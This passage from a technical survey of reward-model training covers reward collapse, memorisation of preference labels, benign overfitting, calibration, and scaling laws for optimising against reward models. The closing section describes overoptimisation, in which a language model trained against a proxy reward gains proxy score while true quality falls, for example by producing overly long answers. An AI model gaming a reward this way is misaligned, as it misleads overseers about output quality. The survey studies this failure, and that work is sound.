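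Label noise should therefore reduce generalised collapse, provided the network averages over it. If people prefer one correct answer over another 52 per cent of the time, a single pass over many similar pairs, with one label each, pushes the reward gap up about as often as down, so the gap stays small. Repeated passes let the network memorise individual labels, and the gap on the training pairs then grows towards its collapsed value. The effect on new prompts depends on how much the memorised labels influence the rewards there.

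Reward models seem to memorise pairwise data quickly. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* tracked a one-billion-parameter model on two sets of real user preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, and found that it had memorised most pairs by the end of training. Commercial developers have met the same problem. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a catastrophic drop in reward model performance on a second epoch. Cohere's team therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons before moving on to 350,000 better ones. This drop is not reward collapse in the sense used here, but it gives developers a reason to stop before collapse through memorisation could develop.

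Data from finished reward models give an indirect check. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied how well reward models select good responses from a pool that mixes many prompts. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 per cent of responses with the highest rewards. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each reward the average reward of other responses to the same prompt that they had generated separately.

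Subtracting each prompt's average reward replaced 23 to 50 per cent of the selected responses, depending on the reward model, and lowered the average helpfulness of the selection for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. If every prompt had the same set of rewards, as in bounded collapse, the averages would be equal and subtracting them would change little. Average rewards in these models therefore differ between prompts, and the differences carry information about quality. The two largest drops in helpfulness came from models trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss function does not fix each prompt's average reward.

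This rules out the strict form of collapse in these models, but not the form in which each prompt's rewards can be shifted by a constant. Testing for that form would require comparing the spread of rewards around each prompt's average with the spread of the human ratings. A researcher could run this test on HelpSteer by converting its ratings to rankings, training for one epoch and for many, and measuring the spread on training and held-out prompts each time.

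### A utility function for each kind of prompt

To prevent collapse, Song and colleagues use the utility function U(z) = z for closed questions and U(z) = −1/z for open-ended ones, so that the two kinds of prompt have different optimal rewards.

This worked in the length experiment. Rewards formed two clusters for the closed questions and a nearly even spread for the open-ended ones, on both the training questions and the 16 test questions.

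The result is less impressive than it sounds. The designers marked each question's type in its text, so the network did not have to infer it, and they set the shape of each type's score distribution by choosing U. If they had swapped the two functions, the theory predicts that the same rankings would have produced clustered scores for open-ended questions and evenly spread scores for closed ones. The experiment shows that a network can apply two different scoring curves when the prompt indicates which to use, but not that it can discover how far apart responses really are.

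Real prompts have no such marker, so someone has to classify them, and many belong to neither type. For example, a proof has steps that can be checked, but proofs also differ in clarity. Travel advice is partly factual and partly a matter of taste.

A more basic problem with U = z is that it always divides a ranking in the middle. This is correct when a question has four right answers and four wrong ones. But if it has two right answers and six wrong ones, the two highest-ranked wrong answers also get a reward of 1, and if it has six right answers and two wrong ones, two of the right answers get 0. With an odd number of responses, the weight on the middle reward is zero, so the objective does not determine that reward.

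Repeated judgements would fix this. Suppose there are two right and six wrong answers, and people always prefer a right answer to a wrong one but split evenly between two of the same kind. Each right answer then wins 93 per cent of its comparisons on average, and each wrong answer wins 36 per cent. U = z separates responses that win more than half their comparisons from the rest, so the division now falls between right and wrong answers.

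But with labels this informative, the choice of U matters much less. The ordinary log-sigmoid would also give the two right answers equal rewards and group the wrong ones well below them, because the even splits already show which answers are equally good. Choosing a utility for each prompt is most necessary when each pair has a single label, which is also when U = z can put the boundary in the wrong place.

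Marking ties records the same information with less effort. Cohere's second training stage used a target probability of 0.5 for pairs that a trusted source had marked as tied and 0.999 for trusted pairs with a clear winner. The loss is lowest at a reward gap of zero for a target of 0.5, and at a gap of log 999, or about 6.9, for a target of 0.999. Two right answers marked as tied therefore get the same reward, and no one has to decide whether the question is closed.

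Ratings contain more information than rankings, since they show how far apart the responses are and their average rating for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on ratings of four responses per prompt and varied only the part of the loss that sets each prompt's average reward. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training with the correct averages raised the helpfulness of the selected responses on held-out prompts by 0.12 points compared with leaving the averages out. Accuracy within prompts was lower, at 75.3 per cent instead of 76.1.

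### Whether factual questions need two-valued rewards

The remedy assumes that answers to a closed question should get one of two rewards, which is common practice in reinforcement learning for mathematics. *OPERA* (2026) gives a mathematical answer a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, but scores open-ended writing with a weighted average of two graded measures. *O²-Searcher* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching, also separates questions with exact answers from open-ended ones. Both base the reward for a closed question on a known answer. A reward model trained on rankings has no such answer, so U = z reproduces the two-valued form of these rewards without checking whether an answer is correct.

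Collapsed rewards can do harm on such questions. If four of eight answers to the question about New Zealand's capital are right, the log σ(4z) rewards in the table give the right answers 1, 1, 0.80 and 0.60, and the top-scoring wrong answer 0.40. The gap between the top-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers is twice the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the top-scoring wrong one. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the top-scoring right answer over the lowest-scoring right one by e^4, or about 55, but the odds of the lowest-scoring right answer over the top-scoring wrong one by only e^2, or about 7. When the order among the right answers is arbitrary, most of this pressure goes toward separating answers that are equally good.

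The order isn't always arbitrary, though. "Wellington" is a better answer than a paragraph that names Wellington and then wrongly calls it the largest city in the country. Among the wrong or incomplete answers, admitting uncertainty is better than confidently naming Sydney. Two-valued rewards erase these differences, so the language model has no incentive to improve on them. A factual question needs a large reward gap between right and wrong answers, plus smaller gaps wherever people care about other differences.

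*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some evidence that training on mathematics, a closed domain, does not require two-valued rewards. Replacing a right-or-wrong check with a reward model, which gives graded scores, changed little on either checkable or open-ended tasks, apart from a loss of a few points on code. Changing the training prompts had a larger effect. With the reward model fixed, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected test of open-ended quality, rose from 34.3 with mathematics prompts to 61.2 with only chat prompts.

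Some prompts fit neither of the two shapes. In 57 of the 378 HelpSteer prompts, or 15 per cent, all four responses had the same human rating. Strictly ranking them would produce rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 under U = z, and 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0 under −1/z. In both cases the rewards span the full range, although annotators rated the responses as equal. A five-point scale is coarse, so some of these responses surely differ in quality, but probably not by the full range.

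*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) presents another way to make rewards depend on the prompt. Its method creates a scoring guide for each prompt in advance, along with small programs that check firm requirements, and combines their results with a separate score for overall quality. The spread of rewards then depends on how many requirements each response meets. Responses that meet the same requirements and are equally good overall can receive the same reward. The method needs no preference labels, so it isn't affected by the information missing from rankings.

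### Replications and disputes

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication or rebuttal. Song and colleagues first presented the work at a 2023 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, and later papers mostly cite it in passing.

The closest independent observation is in *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025). Faria and Smith generated many responses to each prompt, scored them with three reward models, and consistently found two clusters of rewards per prompt. Their published example shows nine prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses each. They suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss causes the clusters by separating preferred responses from rejected ones.

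Faria and Smith's observation is compatible with reward collapse but does not test it. School mathematics problems have right and wrong answers, so a good reward model should produce two clusters on them anyway. Faria and Smith do not check whether the clusters match correctness, and their example includes no open-ended prompts. Their explanation would be much stronger if a request for a short story also produced two clusters.

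Two later papers use similar names for different problems. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) uses "reward collapse" for reinforcement learning runs in which a model's reasoning becomes very short and its accuracy falls. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe "preference collapse", in which a language model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They trace it to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it can occur even with a perfect reward model.

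Xiao and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original paper, cite reward collapse as an example of overfitting that is partly due to limited labels. That explanation is plausible for the StackExchange run, with its 128 prompts and ten epochs. It does not fit the length experiment, where rewards collapsed on new questions after about one pass over 229,376 noiseless comparisons.

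## What is memorised and what carries over to unseen comparisons

A reward model can order a training pair correctly because it learned a rule that also works on new pairs, or because it memorised that pair's label. Training accuracy does not distinguish the two. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova separated them by training the same reward model many times, leaving out different pairs each time.

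### Counterfactual memorisation

The counterfactual memorisation of a comparison is the average probability the model gives to the recorded choice when the comparison is in the training data, minus the average when it is held out.

Suppose these probabilities are 0.95 with the pair in the training data and 0.90 without it. The difference is only 0.05, because the model orders the pair correctly either way. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the difference is 0.65, and the model needs to have seen the label to get the order right. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20 also differ by 0.05, but the model gets that pair wrong either way. Because the difference alone doesn't distinguish this case from the first, Verhoeven and colleagues plot both probabilities for every pair in what they call a memorisation map.

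The measure depends on the size of the reward gap as well as on the order. A pair with a gap of 0.4 when held out and 4 when included in training scores 0.38, even though the model orders it correctly both times.

The experiment used two datasets of real conversations. In PRISM, users in 38 countries scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The first turn of a conversation showed up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models, and later turns showed two answers from the winning model. The scores gave 57,900 comparisons. In the English part of Community, users picked the best of four answers from a single language model. Each pick gave three comparisons, so 45,800 turns gave about 137,000.

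For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on each of 25 random subsets. Every user's comparisons were in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. Splitting by user matters because the model could otherwise learn someone's tastes from their other choices. Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the network. The adapters had 22.5 million parameters, about 2 per cent of the total but almost 400 per PRISM comparison.

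Each run lasted three epochs. Validation accuracy was highest after the first, at about 65 per cent on PRISM and 72 per cent on Community, and fell to 63 and 69 per cent after the third. The researchers deliberately trained past the best point to study memorisation. Their results therefore apply to repeated passes over the data, but do not necessarily show that the models fitted the preference order. A single pass would probably produce weaker signs of memorisation.

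On the resulting maps, most pairs have a high probability in training, and the largest cluster has a high probability both in training and when held out. Few pairs go from near 0 when held out to near 1 in training. But the model's accuracy on held-out PRISM pairs is 63 per cent, so many pairs must lie well outside the largest cluster.

### Wide gaps on easy training pairs

To find out which pairs the model memorises, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated each response with 84 features, such as length and politeness, and added the datasets' own information about users and source models. A small network then predicted each pair's position on the map from these features, explaining 33 to 63 per cent of the variance. The researchers measured each feature group's contribution using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The table gives the average size of these contributions,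 ignoring their sign.

| Dataset | Feature group | Probability in training | Probability when held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Source model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM | Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM | Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community | Strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
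| Community | User background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In PRISM, the strength of a preference is the difference between the user's two scores. As preference strength grows, the probability on training pairs rises steadily, but the contribution of preference strength on held-out pairs stays close to zero except at the extremes. The model therefore learns wide gaps for training pairs with a clear winner but doesn't produce similarly wide gaps for equally clear pairs it has not seen.

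Part of this result may come from the loss function. For PRISM, the researchers added a margin term modelled on Llama 2's, meant to widen the gap when the user's scores are further apart. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, and if the code did too, the term worked against the result. The pattern also appears in Community, whose loss had no such term. But the strength of preference in Community comes from prompts that several users answered, so a one-sided pair can appear in training several times with the same label, which would also widen its gap.

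The contrast with held-out pairs is also less sharp in PRISM than it appears in the table. Strength of preference alone explains 36 per cent of the variance in training probabilities and 30 per cent in held-out ones, compared with 47 and 13 per cent in Community.

Widening the gap on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the Bradley-Terry loss, as Verhoeven and colleagues suggest, but it lowers the loss only slightly. Widening a gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss by 0.11, whereas changing a gap from −2 to 2 lowers it by 2, about 18 times as much. If easy pairs still end up with the widest gaps, their gaps must be much easier for the network to change, and the study does not test why.

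There is similar evidence for direct preference optimization (DPO). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed 1,000 training pairs and found that DPO rarely corrected pairs the model ranked wrongly, and mostly widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise.

Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misallocation, because an ideal model would handle clear pairs by rule and memorise difficult ones. That makes sense when a pair is difficult because the responses differ subtly. But if the difficulty comes from disagreement between people, memorising one person's choice only moves the predicted probability away from the true share of people who prefer that response.

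### Source models and recruitment waves

In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which language model had written each answer. The reward model's input does not include this information, but writing style reveals it. The reward model ranked the 21 source models much as users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When a user rejected an answer from a generally popular model, the reward model's predictions were moderately worse on training pairs and much worse on held-out pairs. The reward model thus learns a general preference for certain sources, which carries over to new pairs, and memorises the exceptions.

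This rule improves accuracy on a test set whose answers come from the same 21 models, but it may fail on answers from other models. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates implied by reward models with those expected from human votes on the Chatbot Arena, and finds that reward models overvalue some language models. A correction based on only two language models also improved agreement with human votes on other models, so the bias seems to have a more general cause than the quirks of individual models.

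User background mattered more in Community, where every answer comes from the same language model. The reward model predicted held-out choices especially poorly for people with at most a secondary education, who made up 14 per cent of users. Nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more such people. The researchers found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or topics, and conclude that the model memorised an artefact of data collection.

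Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data can't separate their effects. Another possible explanation is that these users, around 110 out of 770, have different preferences, which would make the rest of the training data a poor guide to their choices. The problem would then be too little data from a real group of people.

### Length, compliance and their exceptions

Length and compliance had about twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The model usually did well on unseen pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, but it had to memorise pairs in which the shorter answer won. It also generalised to pairs in which the user preferred compliance with the request, but memorised those in which the user preferred a refusal.

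A separate analysis of the response embeddings gave consistent results for PRISM. Pairs with high memorisation often had a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. Pairs that the model ordered correctly whether or not it had trained on them tended to have long, neutral and compliant preferred answers. The analysis showed no clear division of this kind in Community.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models overgeneralise these simple cues. But the same pattern would appear in a model that relied on them exactly as much as people do. Suppose users prefer the longer answer in 80 per cent of pairs and a model has nothing else to go on. The best prediction for every new pair is then a probability of 0.8 for the longer answer. If the model also fits its training labels with a probability of 0.99, the results are:

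| Preferred answer | In training | Held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Shorter | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The model memorises the exceptions much more, yet it relies on length exactly as much as it should. It would be overgeneralising only if it favoured the longer answer more often, or with more confidence, than users do.

### A larger model and the limits of the method

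Repeating the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. Memorisation scores for individual pairs correlated strongly between the two model sizes, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model fitted its training pairs slightly better but improved little on held-out pairs. The repeat used only ten runs, with each pair held out of two of them. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

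Even in the main experiment, each held-out probability is an average of only five runs. If a pair's probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, that average would have a standard error of 0.09, so scores for individual pairs are rough. Because whole users were held out, a pair's score also partly reflects how much the model learned about that user's tastes, although scores varied more within users than between them. The feature analysis is only correlational. Earlier studies found that language models trained with adapters memorise less than fully fine-tuned ones, so a fully fine-tuned reward model might memorise more.

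### When fitting noise does no harm

Two extra epochs lowered the reward models' accuracy on unseen comparisons by only two or three points, although the models had memorised many labels that reflect one person's taste. Some models can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data almost as well as the best possible model of their kind, which is called benign overfitting.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a linear model that predicts a number can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well on new data, provided training picks the shortest weight vector that fits exactly. The inputs need a few directions with high variance, which carry the true pattern, and a very large number of directions with low variance, where the model can store the noise.

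Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples with noisy labels. Ten strong directions, each with variance 1, determine the true values, and 100,000 weak directions, each with variance 0.0001, are irrelevant. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, while the inner product of two inputs' weak parts is typically only about 0.03. To fit a label error of 1, the model adds a small vector along that example's weak part, which changes the prediction for a new input by about 0.03/10, or 0.003. A thousand such changes with random signs add up to about 0.003 × √1000, or 0.1. The model therefore reproduces every label, including the errors, while its predictions for new inputs move by only about a tenth of a typical label error.

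With 2,000 weak directions and the same total variance, new predictions would move by at least 0.7. The total variance of the weak directions also has to be small compared with the number of examples. Here the total variance is 10 and there are 1,000 examples, so the fitted weights keep about 1000/1010, or 99 per cent, of the true pattern in the strong directions. If the total variance were 1,000, they would keep only about half.

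The general result is that noise adds an error of roughly

σ² (k/n + n/R),

up to constant factors. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions, and R is the effective number of weak ones. With weak-direction variances λ_i, R equals (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², which is simply the number of weak directions when their variances are equal. In the example, the formula gives 10/1000 + 1000/100,000, or 0.02. Benign overfitting therefore requires many more weak directions than examples.

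A reward model predicts a choice instead of a number. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, studied the maximum-margin classifier. Gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss moves a linear head towards this classifier when an exact fit exists. In their model, each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre, and a random share η of the training labels is wrong. They prove that the classifier can fit every label, including the wrong ones, while its error on new labels approaches η, the lowest possible.

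The proof requires the random parts of the inputs to be nearly perpendicular, which takes many dimensions. If the variance is equal in every direction and only mild assumptions are made about the distribution, it is sufficient for the number of features to exceed a constant times n², where n is the number of comparisons. Even with a constant of 1, a head with 4,096 features would meet this condition for at most 64 comparisons. Stricter assumptions about the data reduce the number of features required.

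In this limit, the reward gaps keep growing and the classifier becomes almost certain about every pair, however much people disagree about it, so its probabilities can be poor even when its accuracy is good.

### Whether preference data meet the conditions

There appears to be no published proof of benign overfitting for reward models or preference data, and what is known about preference data gives little reason to expect it from a linear head. A linear head probably couldn't exactly fit a dataset the size of Anthropic's.

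Difference vectors also seem far from perpendicular to one another. In much of the theory of benign overfitting for classifiers, the vectors are so close to perpendicular that every training example becomes a support vector. For 100 HH-RLHF pairs, the bound from Sasaki and Sato allowed at most 14.

Training the whole network gives many more adjustable directions, but there is less theory for this case. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require the dimension of the data to be well above the number of examples. The choice of optimiser could matter too, because Adam need not converge to the solution these theorems describe. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that, when training selects a different kind of exact fit, benign overfitting may depend on whether the data are Gaussian,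 which text features are not.

The closest guarantee for noisy preference data covers training that stops early. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO and related methods while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Each prompt belongs to one of two classes, and the preferred answer is one fixed token for the first class and another for the second. With enough examples, the error on new prompts stays below

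c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where d is the number of features, γ measures how tightly each class clusters, and c is a constant. Leaving out c, γ = 1/8 gives 0.47 with 512 features and 0.002 with 4,096. The noise rate does not appear in the bound, but it affects how much data the guarantee needs. When the classes are hard to separate, this amount grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of flipped labels. Going from 10 to 40 per cent flipped labels therefore takes at least 16 times as much data.

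Im and Li also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements expressing certain attitudes, flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy was more robust to the flips for the attitude whose two classes were further apart in the model's features. This result concerns noise that the model has largely averaged out, so it does not show that fitting the noise would be harmless. The flips were random, whereas people's disagreements often follow a pattern that a model could learn.

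The experiment with PRISM and Community offers more direct evidence, and there the overfitting was mildly harmful.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two reward models can fit the same comparisons exactly and still score new responses very differently. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying a linear head to the features of the whole response. An implicit one, as in DPO, uses β times the change in the response's log-probability since the start of training. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types using the same base models, data and loss.

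Implicit and explicit reward models provably generalise differently when responses are a single token, the features stay fixed and an exact fit exists. Gradient descent leads both models to rank every training pair correctly and drives their losses towards zero. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the maximum-margin direction ranks correctly.

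A language model has a separate weight vector for each token it can produce. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities depends only on their own two vectors, because the term that makes the probabilities sum to 1 cancels. Training therefore changes only the vectors of tokens in the training responses, and two unseen tokens keep a reward gap of zero. In the explicit reward model, all responses share one weight vector, so each update raises the reward of any response whose features are closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it contains.

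With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance on paraphrases. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained implicit and explicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ordered all the original responses correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Raising the probability of some words tends to lower that of others that would fit in the same place, so a paraphrase of a preferred response can lose reward.

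On a task without label noise, both types of reward model fitted the training data exactly and still ranked at least 98 per cent of new pairs correctly. The models had to distinguish routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start from routes that do not. The implicit models could not produce a single correct route, which is evidence against the idea that they rank responses badly because they must also learn to write good ones.

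The researchers then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on public preference data, where exact fitting was not part of the design. The table gives accuracy and the average absolute reward gap, in standard deviations of the rewards.

| Training data | Test pairs | Accuracy: explicit (%) | Accuracy: implicit (%) | Gap: explicit | Gap: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
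| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Explicit models handled new wording better, but this advantage did not extend to new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result but expect factors besides wording to affect how well each type generalises.

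### Accuracy, gap size and calibration

In those mathematics and code tests, the explicit models had wider reward gaps but lower accuracy, so a wide gap on a new pair does not guarantee the right order. It also does not guarantee that the model's probability is reliable, which depends on calibration. A reward model is calibrated if people choose the response it scores higher in 80 per cent of the pairs where it gives that response a probability of 80 per cent, and the same holds for every other probability.

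Suppose a model gives every held-out pair a reward gap of 1 and ranks 73 per cent of them correctly. A gap of 1 implies a 73 per cent probability of being correct, so the model is calibrated. If further training triples every gap without changing any order, accuracy stays at 73 per cent but the implied probability rises to 95 per cent. The held-out loss rises from 0.58 to 0.86.

Early reward models were fairly well calibrated. After one epoch of training, the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' models rose with the reward gap much as the sigmoid predicts, though the match was slightly less close for models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports good calibration for a model with 417 million parameters trained on about 93,000 comparisons of summaries. Calibration improved with model size and the amount of data.

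Shen and colleagues point out that if one measures calibration using only the probability of the recorded choice, the correct answer is always "yes", so only a model that is certain and never wrong can have zero calibration error. The study of summaries avoids this problem by taking the probability of whichever response the model favours and checking how often people agree with that preference.

Label noise can improve calibration while reducing accuracy. When Shen and colleagues flipped more of the UltraFeedback labels, calibration error on RewardBench fell. One likely reason is that flipped labels keep the reward gaps between paired responses small, which reduces the model's overconfidence on a new benchmark.

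Calibration can also change while the ranking stays the same. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a sigmoid with an adjustable slope and offset to the reward gaps on half of a benchmark. On the other half, predicted confidence differed from actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. A single adjustment like this corrects gaps that are too wide everywhere, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident when the longer answer is better written and underconfident when it is not, since those errors can cancel in the average.

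No published study appears to have measured how a reward model's calibration changes from epoch to epoch as it overfits, so the available evidence is indirect. On PRISM and Community, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, and the small fall in accuracy afterwards is compatible with either stable or rapidly growing reward gaps. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, validation loss more than doubled while accuracy improved, which is the pattern growing overconfidence produces. Running the same test on a reward model would only require saving the held-out reward gaps after each epoch, since loss, accuracy and calibration can all be calculated from them.

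## How much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports

Optimising against a reward model means favouring the responses with the highest rewards. Some of those responses have high rewards only because the reward model is wrong about them, so its errors do more damage under optimisation than on a random test pair. More preference data reduces these errors, so a developer can optimise further before the errors outweigh the gains.

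### Best-of-N sampling and KL-regularised training

The simplest optimisation method is best-of-N sampling, in which the developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The language model does not change.

KL-regularised training changes the model itself through reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The penalty for moving away from the starting model is β times the KL divergence from that model. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, and average over responses from the new model. The divergence is zero if the model is unchanged, and log 4, or about 1.39, if the new model always gives a response that the starting model gave a quarter of the time.

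Best-of-N sampling also has a KL divergence from the starting model, equal to log N − (N − 1)/N when ties are rare. This is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. Except when N is small, each additional unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

### Why gold reward can fall while proxy reward rises

Measuring the effect of optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so researchers usually use a "gold" reward model in place of people. They train a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimise against the proxy while tracking the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that gold reward rises, levels off and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising.

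Noise explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a response's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy reward is 4 above average has an expected gold reward only 2 above average, because on average half of its lead is error. Noise of this kind slows the gain in gold reward but cannot reverse it, since a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected gold reward.

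Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and strong optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

One test prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold model's scores are sometimes wrong too. The smooth rise and fall in gold reward appears only in averages over many prompts.

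### The first measurements of dataset size

In these experiments the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, held out a tenth of them, and always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

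d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes how quickly gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors counteract that rise. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the largest gain is 1.25. It occurs at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from runs with N up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000.

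Both constants varied smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy, but less smoothly with dataset size. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues caution that other results inside OpenAI contradict this.

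These proxies trained for one epoch. To check whether the small datasets simply gave too few training steps, the researchers also trained for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

For comparison, a tie gives a loss of 0.693. Three extra passes over the same data did not change the gold reward, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. This is evidence that repetition does not replace new data, but it does not test exact fitting, because the researchers do not report training accuracy for these runs and four passes may have left many comparisons in the wrong order.

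New comparisons can also be collected in rounds, each using responses from the current language model. Gao and colleagues calculate from their formula for reinforcement learning that dividing a total distance d into k rounds adds b d log k to the gain, if a and b stay the same in every round.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds, each adding preferences for 1,000 instructions, and trained each proxy for five epochs. Gold reward improved, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than training on only the latest data or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. By the fourth round, the combined dataset was four times as large as either alternative, so its size probably explains part of the advantage.

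### A limit on the gain from M comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a simplified model to derive a formula for the effect of dataset size. The model has a large pool of responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which prompt will come up.

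The starting language model chooses responses without regard to their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimised model may use the dataset, but its average KL divergence from the starting model must not exceed K, the divergence budget. Its gain over μ is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller of the two applies.

**The limit from K.** For any positive number t, a standard inequality from information theory gives

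t × gain ≤ K + log E[e^(t(R − μ))],

where R is the reward of a response from the starting model. These rewards are normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

**The limit from M.** A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. Because rewards are independent, the data provide no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the dataset gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to the current prompt. Someone who knew all their gold rewards could do no better than pick the highest, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. After allowing for random variation in the number of possible answers, the expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

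Neither argument depends on how the developer trains the reward model, so in this simplified world the limit is the same for single-epoch training, order fitting and objective fitting.

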